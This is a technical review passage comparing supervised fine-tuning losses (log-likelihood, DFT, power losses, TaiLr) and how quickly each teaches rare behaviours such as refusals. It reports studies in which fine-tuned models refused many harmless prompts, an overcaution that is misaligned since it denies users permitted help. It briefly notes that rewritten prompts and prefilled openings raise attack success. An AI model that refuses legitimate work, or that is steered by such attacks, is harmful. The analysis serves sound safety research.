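Under greedy decoding instead of sampling, DFT's 21-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B becomes a 2.4-point deficit, mostly because the log-likelihood model does so much better. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT still leads by 12 points, so sharpening can't fully explain its gain there. *InfoSFT* says that SFT generally beats DFT under greedy decoding, but its own score for the 7B model contradicts this.

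The LLaMA rows need more caution. DFT scores 12 points lower with greedy decoding than with sampling, which is more than a nearly deterministic model should lose, so the training must also have differed. *InfoSFT* used half of Wu and colleagues' learning rate for LLaMA-3.1-8B and a fifth of it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the learning rates were the same, and within one set of trained models, DFT was ahead at temperature 0.7 and behind at temperature 0. This is good evidence that the decoding method determined the ranking for the model on which Li and colleagues found their largest gain.

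The replication of the medical experiment used sampled answers, so it is a rough test of the sharpening explanation. Compared with the original study, the linear-probability loss did better against log-likelihood on two of the three models that both studies trained, as expected if sharpening explains the gain, but worse on the third. Other training settings also changed between the studies. Decoding is a less plausible explanation for the puzzle results, since models trained with the linear-probability loss solved none of the puzzles.

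### Learning rate

The linear-probability loss produces smaller gradients than log-likelihood, so a learning rate that suits one may be too low for the other. AdamW removes only part of this bias. For every parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Apart from a small separate shrinkage of the parameters, each step changes the parameter by

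−η · m/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a loss makes every gradient 100 times smaller, m and √v both fall by a factor of 100 and the step stays the same. The cancellation fails if the gradients become so small that ε matters. It also lags, because v remembers earlier steps: when gradients shrink during a run, the steps shrink with them for a while.

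AdamW can't cancel a change in how strongly tokens pull on a parameter relative to one another. Suppose a parameter affects the logits of two demonstrated tokens equally strongly, but the first token, with p = 0.01, pulls it up and the second, with p = 0.5, pulls it down. Under log-likelihood, the pulls are 0.99 up and 0.50 down, for a net pull of 0.49 up. Under the linear-probability loss, they are 0.0099 up and 0.25 down, for a net pull of 0.24 down. AdamW turns these net pulls into steps of about the same size in opposite directions. No learning rate makes the two runs equivalent, but each loss can still have its own best rate, so a comparison at one shared rate may favour either loss.

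Li and colleagues tried eight learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, with one model in each setting. They saw no notable change in performance between about 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, and then generally kept the rate fixed. They don't give the scores, and it would be surprising if a 500-fold change in the rate made so little difference. Wu and colleagues tried four rates within that 500-fold range on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in nearly the same mathematics set-up. They found both losses noticeably worse at 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ than at the two rates in between.

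Wu and colleagues' sweep is still the stronger evidence that the gain comes from the loss. DFT beat standard SFT at all four learning rates, so it also wins when each loss uses its best rate. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on this model, at least within the range they tried. They also varied the batch size from 32 to 256 and saw no consistent effect.

The sweep over model sizes in general instruction tuning is much less secure, because the learning rate fell as the models grew. For the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Li and colleagues list learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ and batch sizes of 8, 4 and 2. If these are the full batch sizes, one pass over the 140,000 examples takes 17,500, 35,000 and 70,000 steps. The size of an AdamW step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so multiplying the rate by the number of steps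 gives a crude measure of how far each model could move. The products are 0.875, 0.07 and 0.07.

By this measure, the smallest model could move more than 12 times as far as the other two. The linear-probability model's win rate rose from 41.0% to 49.6% between the smallest size and the middle one, so the rise may have little to do with size. Low learning rates also tend to pull win rates towards 50%, because both trained models stay close to the same starting point. The further rise to 57.5% at 14 billion parameters is better evidence for an effect of size, since the measure is the same for the two larger models. Training the 3-billion-parameter model at 2 × 10⁻⁶ as well would take little compute and would show how much the learning rate contributed.

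### Answer format and the untuned model

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 0.91% on Li and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks, a score that may partly reflect the format of its answers. An automatic grader gives no credit to a response that has the right number in the middle of a sentence or continues until it reaches the length limit. Wu and colleagues also put every question into the model's default chat template, a conversation layout that a base model may never have learned to follow.

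Accuracy is the share of responses with a gradable answer times the accuracy among those responses. Suppose a model gives a gradable answer 5% of the time and 20% of those are right, so it scores 1%. If training raises the first share to 55% and leaves the second at 20%, the score rises to 11%, about what the linear-probability loss achieved with LLaMA-3.1-8B. These shares are invented. Neither team reports the real ones, so we can't tell how much of the gain is new skill and how much is elicitation, meaning that training brought out an ability the model already had.

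Repeated sampling gives some indication of what a model could already solve before tuning. In the *InfoSFT* tests, untuned LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 3.2% of Math500 correctly with greedy decoding but solved 20.5% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT raised greedy accuracy from 33.2% to 59.2%, while success within eight attempts stayed at about 77%. Log-likelihood raised success within eight attempts to 81.1%. DFT seems to have made this model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

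Few-shot prompting directly controls for format. The evaluator puts a few solved examples in the prompt to show the untuned model what an answer should look like. The main mathematics tables in Li and colleagues' and Wu and colleagues' papers don't include few-shot scores for the untuned model. If the fine-tuned model did no better than this baseline, the training might still be useful, but a developer could get the same benefit from a longer prompt.

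It also helps to compare the result with the developer's official instruction-tuned version of the same model. Li and colleagues do this only for code. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 83.1% after training with the linear-probability loss and 78.8% with log-likelihood, while the official version scored 83.5%. Their result is impressive for a run that used only 75,000 examples, but it also suggests that the base model mostly needed to be shown how to respond. Liu and colleagues' results for general instructions are consistent with this. On the three Qwen2.5 models that had already been instruction-tuned, the averages for DFT and log-likelihood differed by less than a point.

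A comparison between two fine-tuned models can also look like progress when neither has improved on the original. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, with several losses at the same learning rate. They then counted the problems each model solved in one attempt and within four, sampling at temperature 0.6 for Math500 and 0.8 for HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming test.

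| | Math500, one attempt | Math500, four attempts | HumanEval+, one attempt | HumanEval+, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.11 | 71.23 | 45.49 | 71.56 |
| Log-likelihood | 27.98 | 54.91 | 44.18 | 69.56 |
| DFT | 47.73 | 59.57 | 64.12 | 69.98 |

On Math500, DFT scores 20 points higher than log-likelihood but slightly lower than the untuned model. On HumanEval+, it beats the untuned model by almost 19 points with one attempt but has no advantage with four. These results show why every table should include the untuned model. However, they come from a single training seed, and the chat data wasn't meant to teach mathematics, so they provide little evidence about which loss is best for a mathematics dataset.

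The grading rule can change such comparisons too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report scores on a small version of GSM-Plus, a set of school arithmetic problems, under a strict and a flexible rule for finding the answer in a model's output. The untuned model scored 51.92% under the strict rule and 60.21% under the flexible one, while DFT scored 45.58% and 44.50%, so the untuned model led by about 6 points under the strict rule and 16 under the flexible one. DFT can also lose points because of answer format. On a group of reasoning tasks graded by exact match, its score fell from 16.40% to 0.40%, which looks more like a change in how the model writes its answers than a loss of reasoning.

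### A protocol for comparing losses

The following steps would separate most of these explanations.

1. Remove any training problems that also appear in the tests. Set aside one group of problems for choosing settings and another for the final scores, and give every loss the same demonstrations in the same order.

2. Train with each loss at four or more learning rates, each about three times the last, and choose the best on the first group of problems. If the best rate is the highest or lowest tried, extend the range. A loss with an extra setting, such as α or a threshold, gets more chances to win by luck, so allow log-likelihood the same total number of trials.

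3. Repeat the best run for each loss until there are three seeds, and publish every score. With two losses and four rates, this takes 12 runs in all. More seeds don't make up for a small test: at 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.2 points on 500 problems and 5.4 points on the 83 competition problems that *InfoSFT* uses alongside Math500.

4. Score every model at temperature 0 and temperature 1, and record the share of gradable answers. Include the untuned model, with and without few-shot examples, and the official instruction-tuned version. Then lower the temperature of the log-likelihood model until its average next-token entropy matches that of the linear-probability model. If the accuracies now match as well, the developer could have changed a decoder setting instead of the loss.

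5. Measure success within k attempts. If n sampled answers to a problem include c correct ones, the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct answer is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers out of 16, this gives 73% for k = 4. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues already drew 16 answers to each mathematics problem, so they could compute this for any k up to 16 without further sampling.

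6. Test at least one ability that the training data doesn't cover, at every learning rate. *InfoSFT* does this for a science task, plotting accuracy on the new task against the average of three tests of coding, instruction following and mathematics, for ten combinations of learning rate and number of passes. The full sweep matters because, as Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found, a smaller learning rate can by itself preserve much of a model's general ability at a similar level of performance on the target task. A comparison at one rate could easily credit the loss with that effect.

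## Teaching a behaviour the base model rarely produces

Even a carefully controlled comparison on mathematics tests a skill that the base model already partly has. Developers also fine-tune models for behaviours that base models rarely produce, such as declining a request, admitting ignorance or answering in an unfamiliar format. Demonstrations of these behaviours depend on a few tokens that start with very low probabilities, and α strongly affects how quickly those tokens become likely.

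### How long a rare token takes to become likely

Suppose the logits in one context are free parameters and training follows gradient flow. A power loss raises the demonstrated token's logit at the rate p^α(1 − p) and lowers every other logit at the rate p^α·p_i. Multiplying each rate by the derivative of p with respect to that logit and adding the results gives

dp/dt = p^(1+α) × [(1 − p)² + Σ p_i²]

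where the sum runs over the other tokens. While p is small, the bracket is between about 1 and 2, so the growth rate is roughly proportional to p^(1+α). Setting the bracket to 1 and integrating from a starting probability p₀ to a target δ gives the time

T = (p₀^(−α) − δ^(−α))/α

or log(δ/p₀) for log-likelihood. For small p₀, the time therefore grows as log(1/p₀) under log-likelihood and as p₀^(−α)/α under the other losses. This table gives the time to reach a probability of 0.5. One unit is one step with a learning rate of 1, or ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

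| Starting probability | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 17 | 98 |
| 0.0001 | 8.5 | 14 | 197 | about 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 29 | 1,997 | about 1,000,000 |

Under log-likelihood, a small token probability p doubles at regular intervals. Under the linear-probability loss, the first doubling is the slowest and takes half of the total time, so a run that stops early may show no sign that the token is becoming more likely.

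The approximation makes little difference. When the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, the exact times starting from a probability of 0.0001 are 10.2, 201 and 10,017 units for α = 0, 0.5 and 1. If one other token holds all the remaining probability, these times are halved.

*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) proves the same scaling for any differentiable model whose gradient of log p stays within fixed bounds. It also proves that neither minibatches nor the influence of other examples can make learning faster than this scaling allows, but the proof assumes that every example starts out unlikely. A demonstration in SFT usually also contains many likely tokens. These tokens have larger gradients, which can raise or lower the rare token's probability through shared parameters, so that probability can rise much sooner than the formula predicts,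 or not at all.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent with the same learning rate for every loss. If every token in a batch were equally rare, AdamW would scale up their small gradients, and the tokens would become likely at about the same speed under every loss. But AdamW can't change the relative weights of tokens in a mixed batch, and Lin and Ie make the same point about whole examples. For a typical fine-tuning run, the rare token's share of the total weight is therefore more informative than the times in the table.

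### A refusal that the model can finish but not begin

Suppose a demonstration is a 20-token refusal of a dangerous request. The base model would normally start to comply, so it gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.001. A refusal is predictable once it has begun, so the model gives each of the other 19 tokens a probability of 0.9.

Suppose the first of 20 tokens has probability 0.001 and the other 19 have probability 0.9 each. Under log-likelihood, the first token has a weight of 0.999 and the others total 19 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the first has about 34% of the total weight. Under the linear-probability loss, the weights are 0.001 and 19 × 0.09 = 1.71, and the first token's share falls to 0.06%. If the loss uses probability raised to the power α, the share is 21% at α = 0.1 and 1.7% at α = 0.5. Under a thresholded loss that skips tokens with probability below 0.2, the first token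 has zero weight.

Training with the linear-probability loss might then raise the probability of each later token from 0.9 to 0.99 while hardly changing that of the first. The model would finish 83% of the refusals it began, up from 14%, but it would still begin a refusal only one time in a thousand.

The usual measurements would not reveal this failure. The mean token probability rises from 0.86 to 0.94 because teacher forcing supplies the opening that the model would not have written. The initial 0.86 is already higher than the means Li and colleagues measured on mathematics, so a developer who relied on the mean would conclude that the prior was strong and choose the loss that is worst at teaching the refusal.

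The first token doesn't always determine whether the model produces the behaviour. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that "I" is not specific to refusals, since it begins both "I can't fulfill that request" and "I can help". Here "can't" is the deciding token, but the calculation is the same wherever the rare token appears.

The same work shows how to measure a behaviour that is too rare to appear in samples. It computed the log-probability of this fixed refusal on 658 pairs of original and rewritten prompts, chosen because an aligned model didn't visibly refuse the rewritten versions. The average was −24.5 for the originals and −8.4 for the rewritten prompts, a probability ratio of about ten million. The same measurement on the deciding token alone would show whether a model was learning to refuse long before refusals appeared in its samples.

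No published work seems to have tested refusal training with the linear-probability loss or DFT, so it is a prediction that models trained with them will fail to begin refusals. Refusals are easy to teach with log-likelihood. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

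The more common problem with log-likelihood is that the model starts to refuse harmless requests. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three models trained only on refusals refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and two Qwen models did so within 30. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports the same problem in six models and five categories of harm, with about 700 training examples for each pairing of model and category. The models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 19% to 99% of harmless ones.

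A higher α would probably slow the learning of refusals to both harmful and harmless prompts, so it wouldn't make the model more selective. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* restored some selectivity by adding helpful answers to the data. Models trained on its chosen mixtures refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. Such mixtures could cause a problem with the linear-probability loss, which favours the most common opening in a given context. If the model can't yet tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, they are effectively one context, and a 5% share of refusals is a small minority in it.

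### Uncertainty, formats and facts

Admissions of uncertainty have the same structure as refusals. A base model that would normally guess gives "I'm not sure" a low probability, but predicts the rest of the sentence well after those words. The model should therefore learn such admissions slowly under the linear-probability loss. If most demonstrations give confident answers, the loss should also favour those answers wherever the model can't yet tell which questions it can answer.

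A new output format is easier to learn if every demonstration opens with the same token, because every gradient then raises that token's probability. If the probability starts at 0.001 and each demonstration provides one step with a learning rate of 1, the linear-probability loss needs about 1,000 demonstrations to bring it to 0.5, and log-likelihood needs about six. A dataset of 10,000 examples could therefore be enough to learn the format with either loss. A format whose unusual tokens vary from one example to the next would not have this advantage.

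New facts are harder to teach because each depends on its own token, such as a name or a date, and may appear in only one demonstration. DFT's drop in accuracy on Natural Questions fits this pattern. *Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* also argues that DFT's vanishing gradients on unlikely tokens make new concepts harder to learn, and proposes blending the two losses.

### Starting from almost no success

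The linear-probability loss did worse than log-likelihood on the keyboard-character puzzles and in low-resource languages. Lin and Ie tested the predicted dependence on α in models that almost never succeeded at first. They used a related method that doesn't need written reasoning for the model to imitate. The model samples its own reasoning 16 or 32 times per question, and the program computes the probability of the correct answer after each sample. The average of these probabilities estimates P, the chance that the model answers correctly in exactly the required form. Training applies the power loss to P.

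They removed the task description and formatting instructions from the prompts, so the models had to discover both the method and the format. For the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, the estimate of P was at most 10⁻⁸ for every question in the first training batch. The next table gives single-attempt accuracy, in percent, on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports.

| α | Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
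|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log-likelihood) | 21.9 | 38.4 | 33.8 |
| 0.15 | – | 45.0 | – |
| 0.25 | 30.5 | 0 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | – | 43.7 |
| 0.75 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 (linear probability) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model has a sharp limit on α above which it learns nothing. The same settings failed on HotPotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and Gemma also failed on MuSiQue at α = 0.5. The RL algorithm GRPO, which learns only from sampled answers that are correct, scored zero in all nine cases.

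The formula predicts such a limit for a fixed training budget, because the amount of training needed rises steeply with α. Raising P from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 takes about 20 units at α = 0, 700 at α = 0.25, 63,000 at α = 0.5 and a billion at α = 1.

Part of the failure may be numerical. With P near 10⁻⁹, the gradients of the linear-probability loss could be much smaller than AdamW's ε, which is often 10⁻⁸, so AdamW would no longer scale them up enough. A run with a smaller ε would help separate this effect from that of the examples' relative weights.

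Models trained with log-likelihood always learned something, but a small positive α usually gave better results. One likely reason is that Lin and Ie have to estimate P from a few samples, which biases the gradient more when α is smaller. This doesn't apply to SFT, where the softmax gives every token probability exactly. Most of the results come from a single seed, although Lin and Ie repeated the α = 0.25 runs on the smallest model three times.

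Token-level SFT should also be less extreme because the loss weights each token separately. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the chance of producing the whole sequence is 10⁻¹⁰, but the linear-probability loss still gives each token a weight of 0.09. The experiment therefore supports the predicted effect of α on rare successes, but its limits can't be used as settings for SFT.

### Long reasoning demonstrations

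Long reasoning is a more familiar example of a behaviour that a base model may rarely produce. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematical solutions of three lengths. The short solutions came from NuminaMath and averaged 426 tokens. Qwen3-4B wrote the medium solutions, which averaged 1,337 tokens, and, in its thinking mode, the long ones, which averaged 9,062. This table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the log-likelihood result first and the linear-probability result second.

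| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

The linear-probability loss scores 8.5 to 14.6 points higher than log-likelihood on short solutions, slightly higher on medium ones, and 5.1 to 29.4 points lower on long ones. All these scores come from sampling at temperature 1.0, which favours sharper models, so log-likelihood did better on long solutions despite being at a disadvantage from the decoding method.

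Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute the reversal to rare tokens. They argue that unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, whereas the long solutions are full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which mark where the writer checks a step or tries another approach. If the model doesn't learn these transitions, it can't reproduce the reasoning that makes the long solutions useful.

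The response lengths fit this explanation. After training on long solutions with the linear-probability loss, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 29,192 tokens, compared with 13,817 after log-likelihood, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 20,866, compared with 12,548. These two models may not have learned when to stop, which they had to learn from a single marker at the end of each demonstration. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote only 6,176 tokens, compared with 12,211 after log-likelihood, perhaps because it learned too few of the transitions that extend a solution.

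The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because it comes from vocabulary and response lengths rather than the probabilities of the transition words. The three datasets also differ in more than length, since the short solutions come from a different source and the models trained on them once rather than three times. Training used the same untuned settings, including the learning rate, for both losses. Length alone evidently doesn't determine which loss is better, since the ranking on the long solutions of OpenR1-Math depended on the model.

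With the medium solutions, some models solved fewer problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained with the linear-probability loss than with log-likelihood. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the figures were 62.5% and 69.6%, although average accuracy differed by only 1.3 points. The untuned model solved 62.8%. The gap was also about 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but it was less than a point for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the linear-probability loss was a point ahead for the Llama model. Only Qwen3-4B-Base did not improve on its untuned score on this measure when trained with the linear-probability loss. The loss seems to have made this model's common solutions more reliable without adding rarer ones.

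### When neglecting rare tokens is useful

Giving little weight to improbable tokens could also protect a model from bad demonstrations. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.9. These tokens get the same weights as those in the refusal example, so the linear-probability loss should leave the model's tendency to refuse mostly intact. This is again a prediction, and the protection would be incomplete because the model would still get better at continuing harmful answers. An attacker who could supply the opening words might then get a more useful response than before fine-tuning. Someone who controls the training code could also use a different loss.

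Lin and Ie use the same mathematics to derive the protection from wrong labels. In their two-label example, a rare wrong label takes longer to become likely when α is higher, and the time depends on the same power of the label's starting probability as it does for a correct label. At α = 1, the wrong label's probability falls from the start if fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

They tested this prediction by replacing 20% of the training answers on FinQA with answers to other questions. For Qwen 3 0.6B, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% under log-likelihood, but only from 30.5% to 29.6% at α = 0.25. The smaller fall supports the theory, though the two results with replaced answers each come from a single run.

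The linear-probability loss protects against mistakes in the training data only if the model gives those mistakes low probability. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained models on 25,778 solutions with wrong final answers and compared them with models trained on 22,222 correct solutions to problems from the same set. Across four models, the wrong solutions lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point under log-likelihood and 0.8 under the linear-probability loss. The harm was small under both losses, and the linear-probability loss barely reduced it. A capable model had written the wrong solutions, and many contained only a small slip in otherwise sound reasoning. Plausible slips can have high probabilities, so down-weighting unlikely tokens wouldn't suppress them.

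The same may be true of some data that weakens safety training. *Safety Offset Learning* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on its rewritten prompts raised the success rate of attacks more than several control datasets did. If a model already answers such prompts without refusing, the answers in the training data may consist mostly of likely tokens, and the linear-probability loss would reinforce them.

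### Comparing the remedies

A developer can teach a rare behaviour while keeping much of the linear-probability loss's resistance to noise, but each method requires knowing something about which tokens matter or when to intervene. This table applies the formula to the 20-token refusal, whose first token starts at a probability of 0.001. The figures are calculated, not measured in experiments.

| Method | First token's initial share of the weight | Time to reach 0.5 |
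|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 34% | 6.2 |
| Linear probability | 0.06% | 998 |
| Log-likelihood until p = 0.1, then linear probability | 34% | 13 |
| Linear probability, with an opening that starts at 0.01 | 0.6% | 98 |
| Linear probability, with the first token exempt | 37% | 6.2 |
| Linear probability, with a minimum weight of 0.1 | 5.5% | 54 |

Starting with log-likelihood and raising α later uses each loss where it is most effective. Lin and Ie interpret the usual SFT followed by RL as an abrupt change from α = 0 to α = 1. They leave gradual changes to future work, and Li and colleagues suggest, but don't test, losses that adapt during training. The probability of the deciding tokens is a better guide to when to switch than the mean token probability, which can be high from the start. The main risk is that the first stage also makes some mistakes likely, which the second stage may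 then reinforce.

Rewriting the demonstrations in the model's own words makes them easier to learn, but it often can't make the deciding token likely. A model that never refuses will produce a refusal only if the prompt asks for one, and if the developer removes that instruction before training, the refusal's opening becomes unlikely again. Rewriting is more useful for choosing among acceptable openings. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.01 and "I" has 0.001, starting with "Sorry" cuts the time needed to learn the opening under the linear-probability loss by a factor of ten. There is less choice of wording when teaching a new fact, because the name or date has to stay.

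The form of the demonstrations still matters when the loss changes. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compared four versions of the training data for the same mathematics problems and found that high-reward data harmed small models under both log-likelihood and DFT.

Keeping the task instruction in the prompt is another way to raise the starting probability. In Lin and Ie's experiments, GRPO scored zero on FinQA without instructions, but with them it reached 17.6% on the smallest model. However, the model may then show the behaviour only when the instruction is present.

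Exempting the deciding tokens gives them their full log-likelihood weight and applies the linear-probability loss to the rest. With a second mask, `decide`, that marks these tokens, the earlier pseudocode needs one more line:

```
weight = where(decide == 1, 1, weight)
```

Exempting the important tokens is simple for refusals, formats and end-of-response markers, because the developer knows where those tokens are. Exempting the first few tokens, instead of only the first, also covers cases where "can't" matters more than "I". For facts and reasoning steps, a person or a language model has to label the tokens. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro for this. Any mistake among the exempt tokens also gets full weight.

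A minimum weight, as in GOLD, requires no labels. While a token's probability is below the minimum, it grows exponentially, as under log-likelihood but more slowly. With a minimum of 0.1, a token that starts at 0.0001 needs 77 units to reach 0.5, compared with about 10,000 without the minimum. But the minimum applies to typing errors as well as to names the model has never learned, so very unlikely mistakes also get a tenth of their log-likelihood weight. A developer who can identify the deciding tokens in advance can avoid this by exempting only those tokens from the probability weighting.

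## Losses between log-likelihood and linear probability

A developer who can't tell in advance which tokens matter has to apply the same loss to all of them. Several proposed losses give unlikely tokens less weight than log-likelihood does but more than linear probability does. They are derived from quite different theories, but a simple identity puts most of them on one scale.

### The update as a pull towards a softened target

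Cross-entropy can use any target distribution Q over the vocabulary, not only one with all its probability on the demonstrated token. The loss is then −Σ Q_k log p_k. Since log p_k is the logit z_k minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and the Q_k add up to 1, the gradient on logit k is p_k − Q_k. The power loss has a gradient of −p^α(1 − p) on the demonstrated token's logit and p^α·p_i on every other. Setting the two gradients equal gives

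Q_y = p^α + (1 − p^α)·p, and Q_i = (1 − p^α)·p_i for every other token i.

DFT's softened target extends to the whole power family. The demonstrated token's share becomes p^α, and the remaining 1 − p^α is spread according to the model's current distribution. This table shows the values for a token at p = 0.1.

| α | Share for the demonstrated token | Its target probability | Token weight |
|---|---|---|---|
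| 0 (log-likelihood) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 (linear probability) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The token weight is the distance from the current probability to the target.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (June 2026) derives such a target for any differentiable token loss by subtracting the loss's logit gradient from the model's probabilities. It calls the target more fundamental than the loss, but that claim is too strong, because the target changes whenever the model does. Under the linear-probability loss, once a model reached the target of 0.19, the target would become 0.34, then 0.57, and would stop changing only at 1. The target also depends on the scale of the loss. Halving the log-likelihood loss halves the share for every demonstrated token, yet it would hardly change a run with AdamW.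 Under focal loss with γ = 2, the target for a token at p = 0.01 is 1.07, which is not a valid probability.

The identity is still useful because it separates how much of the target goes to the demonstrated token from where the rest goes. In the power family, the rest goes to the model's own current distribution, which adds nothing to the gradient. *SoFT* (2026) writes many fine-tuning methods in a related form, with one coefficient for learning the demonstrated token and another for staying close to the base model. Using the base model instead of the current one changes where training ends. Suppose the demonstrated token has a constant share of 0.5 and the base model gives it a probability of 0.1. If the rest follows the base model, training stops when the token's probability reaches the fixed target of 0.55, whereas if it follows the current model, the probability keeps rising towards 1.

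### One exponent for the whole run, or a schedule

The simplest compromise is a fixed α between 0 and 1. For very unlikely tokens the weight is close to p^α, so a token at p = 0.001 gets a weight of 0.50 at α = 0.1 but only 0.03 at α = 0.5. Li and colleagues tested a range of α values and found no single value that was best for both mathematics and the puzzles. A compromise seems more likely to help with long reasoning demonstrations, where log-likelihood overtook the linear-probability loss, but Yu, Liang and colleagues trained only with those two losses.

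An α between 0 and 1 can also be useful for reasons unrelated to noise. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies the power loss in models that fill several masked positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It applies the loss to the joint probability of all the missing tokens and proves that an unrestricted predictor would fit a lower-temperature version of the true distribution. The optimum is different for a predictor that treats each position independently. For example, if two blanks contain "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, an independent predictor trained with log-likelihood gives each word a probability of 0.5, so half its outputs mix the two names. With the power loss, the optimum in this example is to always produce the same name once α exceeds ½. Ordinary SFT doesn't have this problem, because each prediction can depend on the words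 before it.

Lin and Ie treat SFT followed by RL as a schedule that jumps from α = 0 to α = 1 during training. Their loss scores only the answer, and at α = 0 it is −log P, where P is the probability of the right answer. They prove that the loss for SFT on written reasoning equals −log P plus the entropy of the annotators' reasoning, plus the KL divergence from that reasoning to the model's own reasoning given the right answer. Suppose a model always gets the right answer and uses two methods equally often, while every demonstration uses the first. Then −log P is zero, but the SFT loss is 0.69 because the model uses the demonstrated method only half the time. The first stage of the usual pipeline therefore trains the model to reason like the annotators, in addition to minimizing the α = 0 loss on answers.

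The timing of a schedule could matter a great deal for rare tokens. Under the same gradient-flow approximation as before, a token that starts at probability 0.001 needs about 6 units of training to reach 0.5 with log-likelihood and 998 with the linear-probability loss. If α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 units, the token reaches 0.5 after about 15. If α rises over 10 units instead, the token is still below 0.01 when the ramp ends and takes about 175 units in total to reach 0.5. A schedule tied to the step count can therefore cause a long delay for any token that learns slightly too slowly.

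### TaiLr and total variation distance

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* introduced an interpolation called TaiLr in 2023, before the recent work on DFT. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when a model gives an observed text zero probability, so a few bad examples can't dominate it. The paper illustrates this by fitting one bell curve to data with two unequal peaks. Minimising the KL divergence spreads the curve across both peaks and the empty gap between them, which in text corresponds to garbled output that resembles nothing in the data. Minimising total variation distance instead fits the curve to the larger peak.

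The true distribution of the next token is unknown, so the derivation replaces it with one that puts all its probability on the observed token. The distance between this distribution and the model's is 1 − p, the linear-probability loss. The average loss is an upper bound on the model's distance from the true distribution, but minimising the bound can increase that distance. In the 60/40 case, a model that always picks the more common token has the lowest average loss, but its distance from the true distribution is 0.40, while a model that matches the frequencies has a distance of 0.

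Single observed tokens also make a noisy estimate when many continuations are possible. TaiLr therefore mixes the observed token, with share γ, and the model's own distribution, with share 1 − γ. The resulting loss multiplies −log p by

p / (γ + (1 − γ)p)

and treats this factor as a constant. At γ = 0 the factor is 1, which gives log-likelihood, and at γ = 1 it is p, which gives DFT. Its gradient is the same as that of

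−log(γ + (1 − γ)p) / (1 − γ)

which is ordinary log-likelihood with a floor of γ under the probability. For p well above γ, TaiLr behaves like log-likelihood. For p well below γ, the weight is about p/γ, so at γ = 0.1 a very unlikely token gets ten times the weight it has under the linear-probability loss. The same token that starts at 0.001 would need about 105 units to reach 0.5.

The second formula also shows where training would end with unlimited data, and TaiLr's endpoint differs from the power family's in a way that could suit text. At γ = 0.1, TaiLr barely changes true frequencies of 60% and 40%, which become 62% and 38%, but it turns 95% and 5% into 100% and 0%. In the second case, the power loss at α = 0.1 would leave the rarer token at about 4%. At α = 0.5 it would nearly remove that token, but it would also turn 60/40 into 69/31. TaiLr could in principle remove a 5% error rate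 without reducing stylistic variety, though it would also remove refusals that make up 5% of responses if the model couldn't tell the refused prompts from the others.

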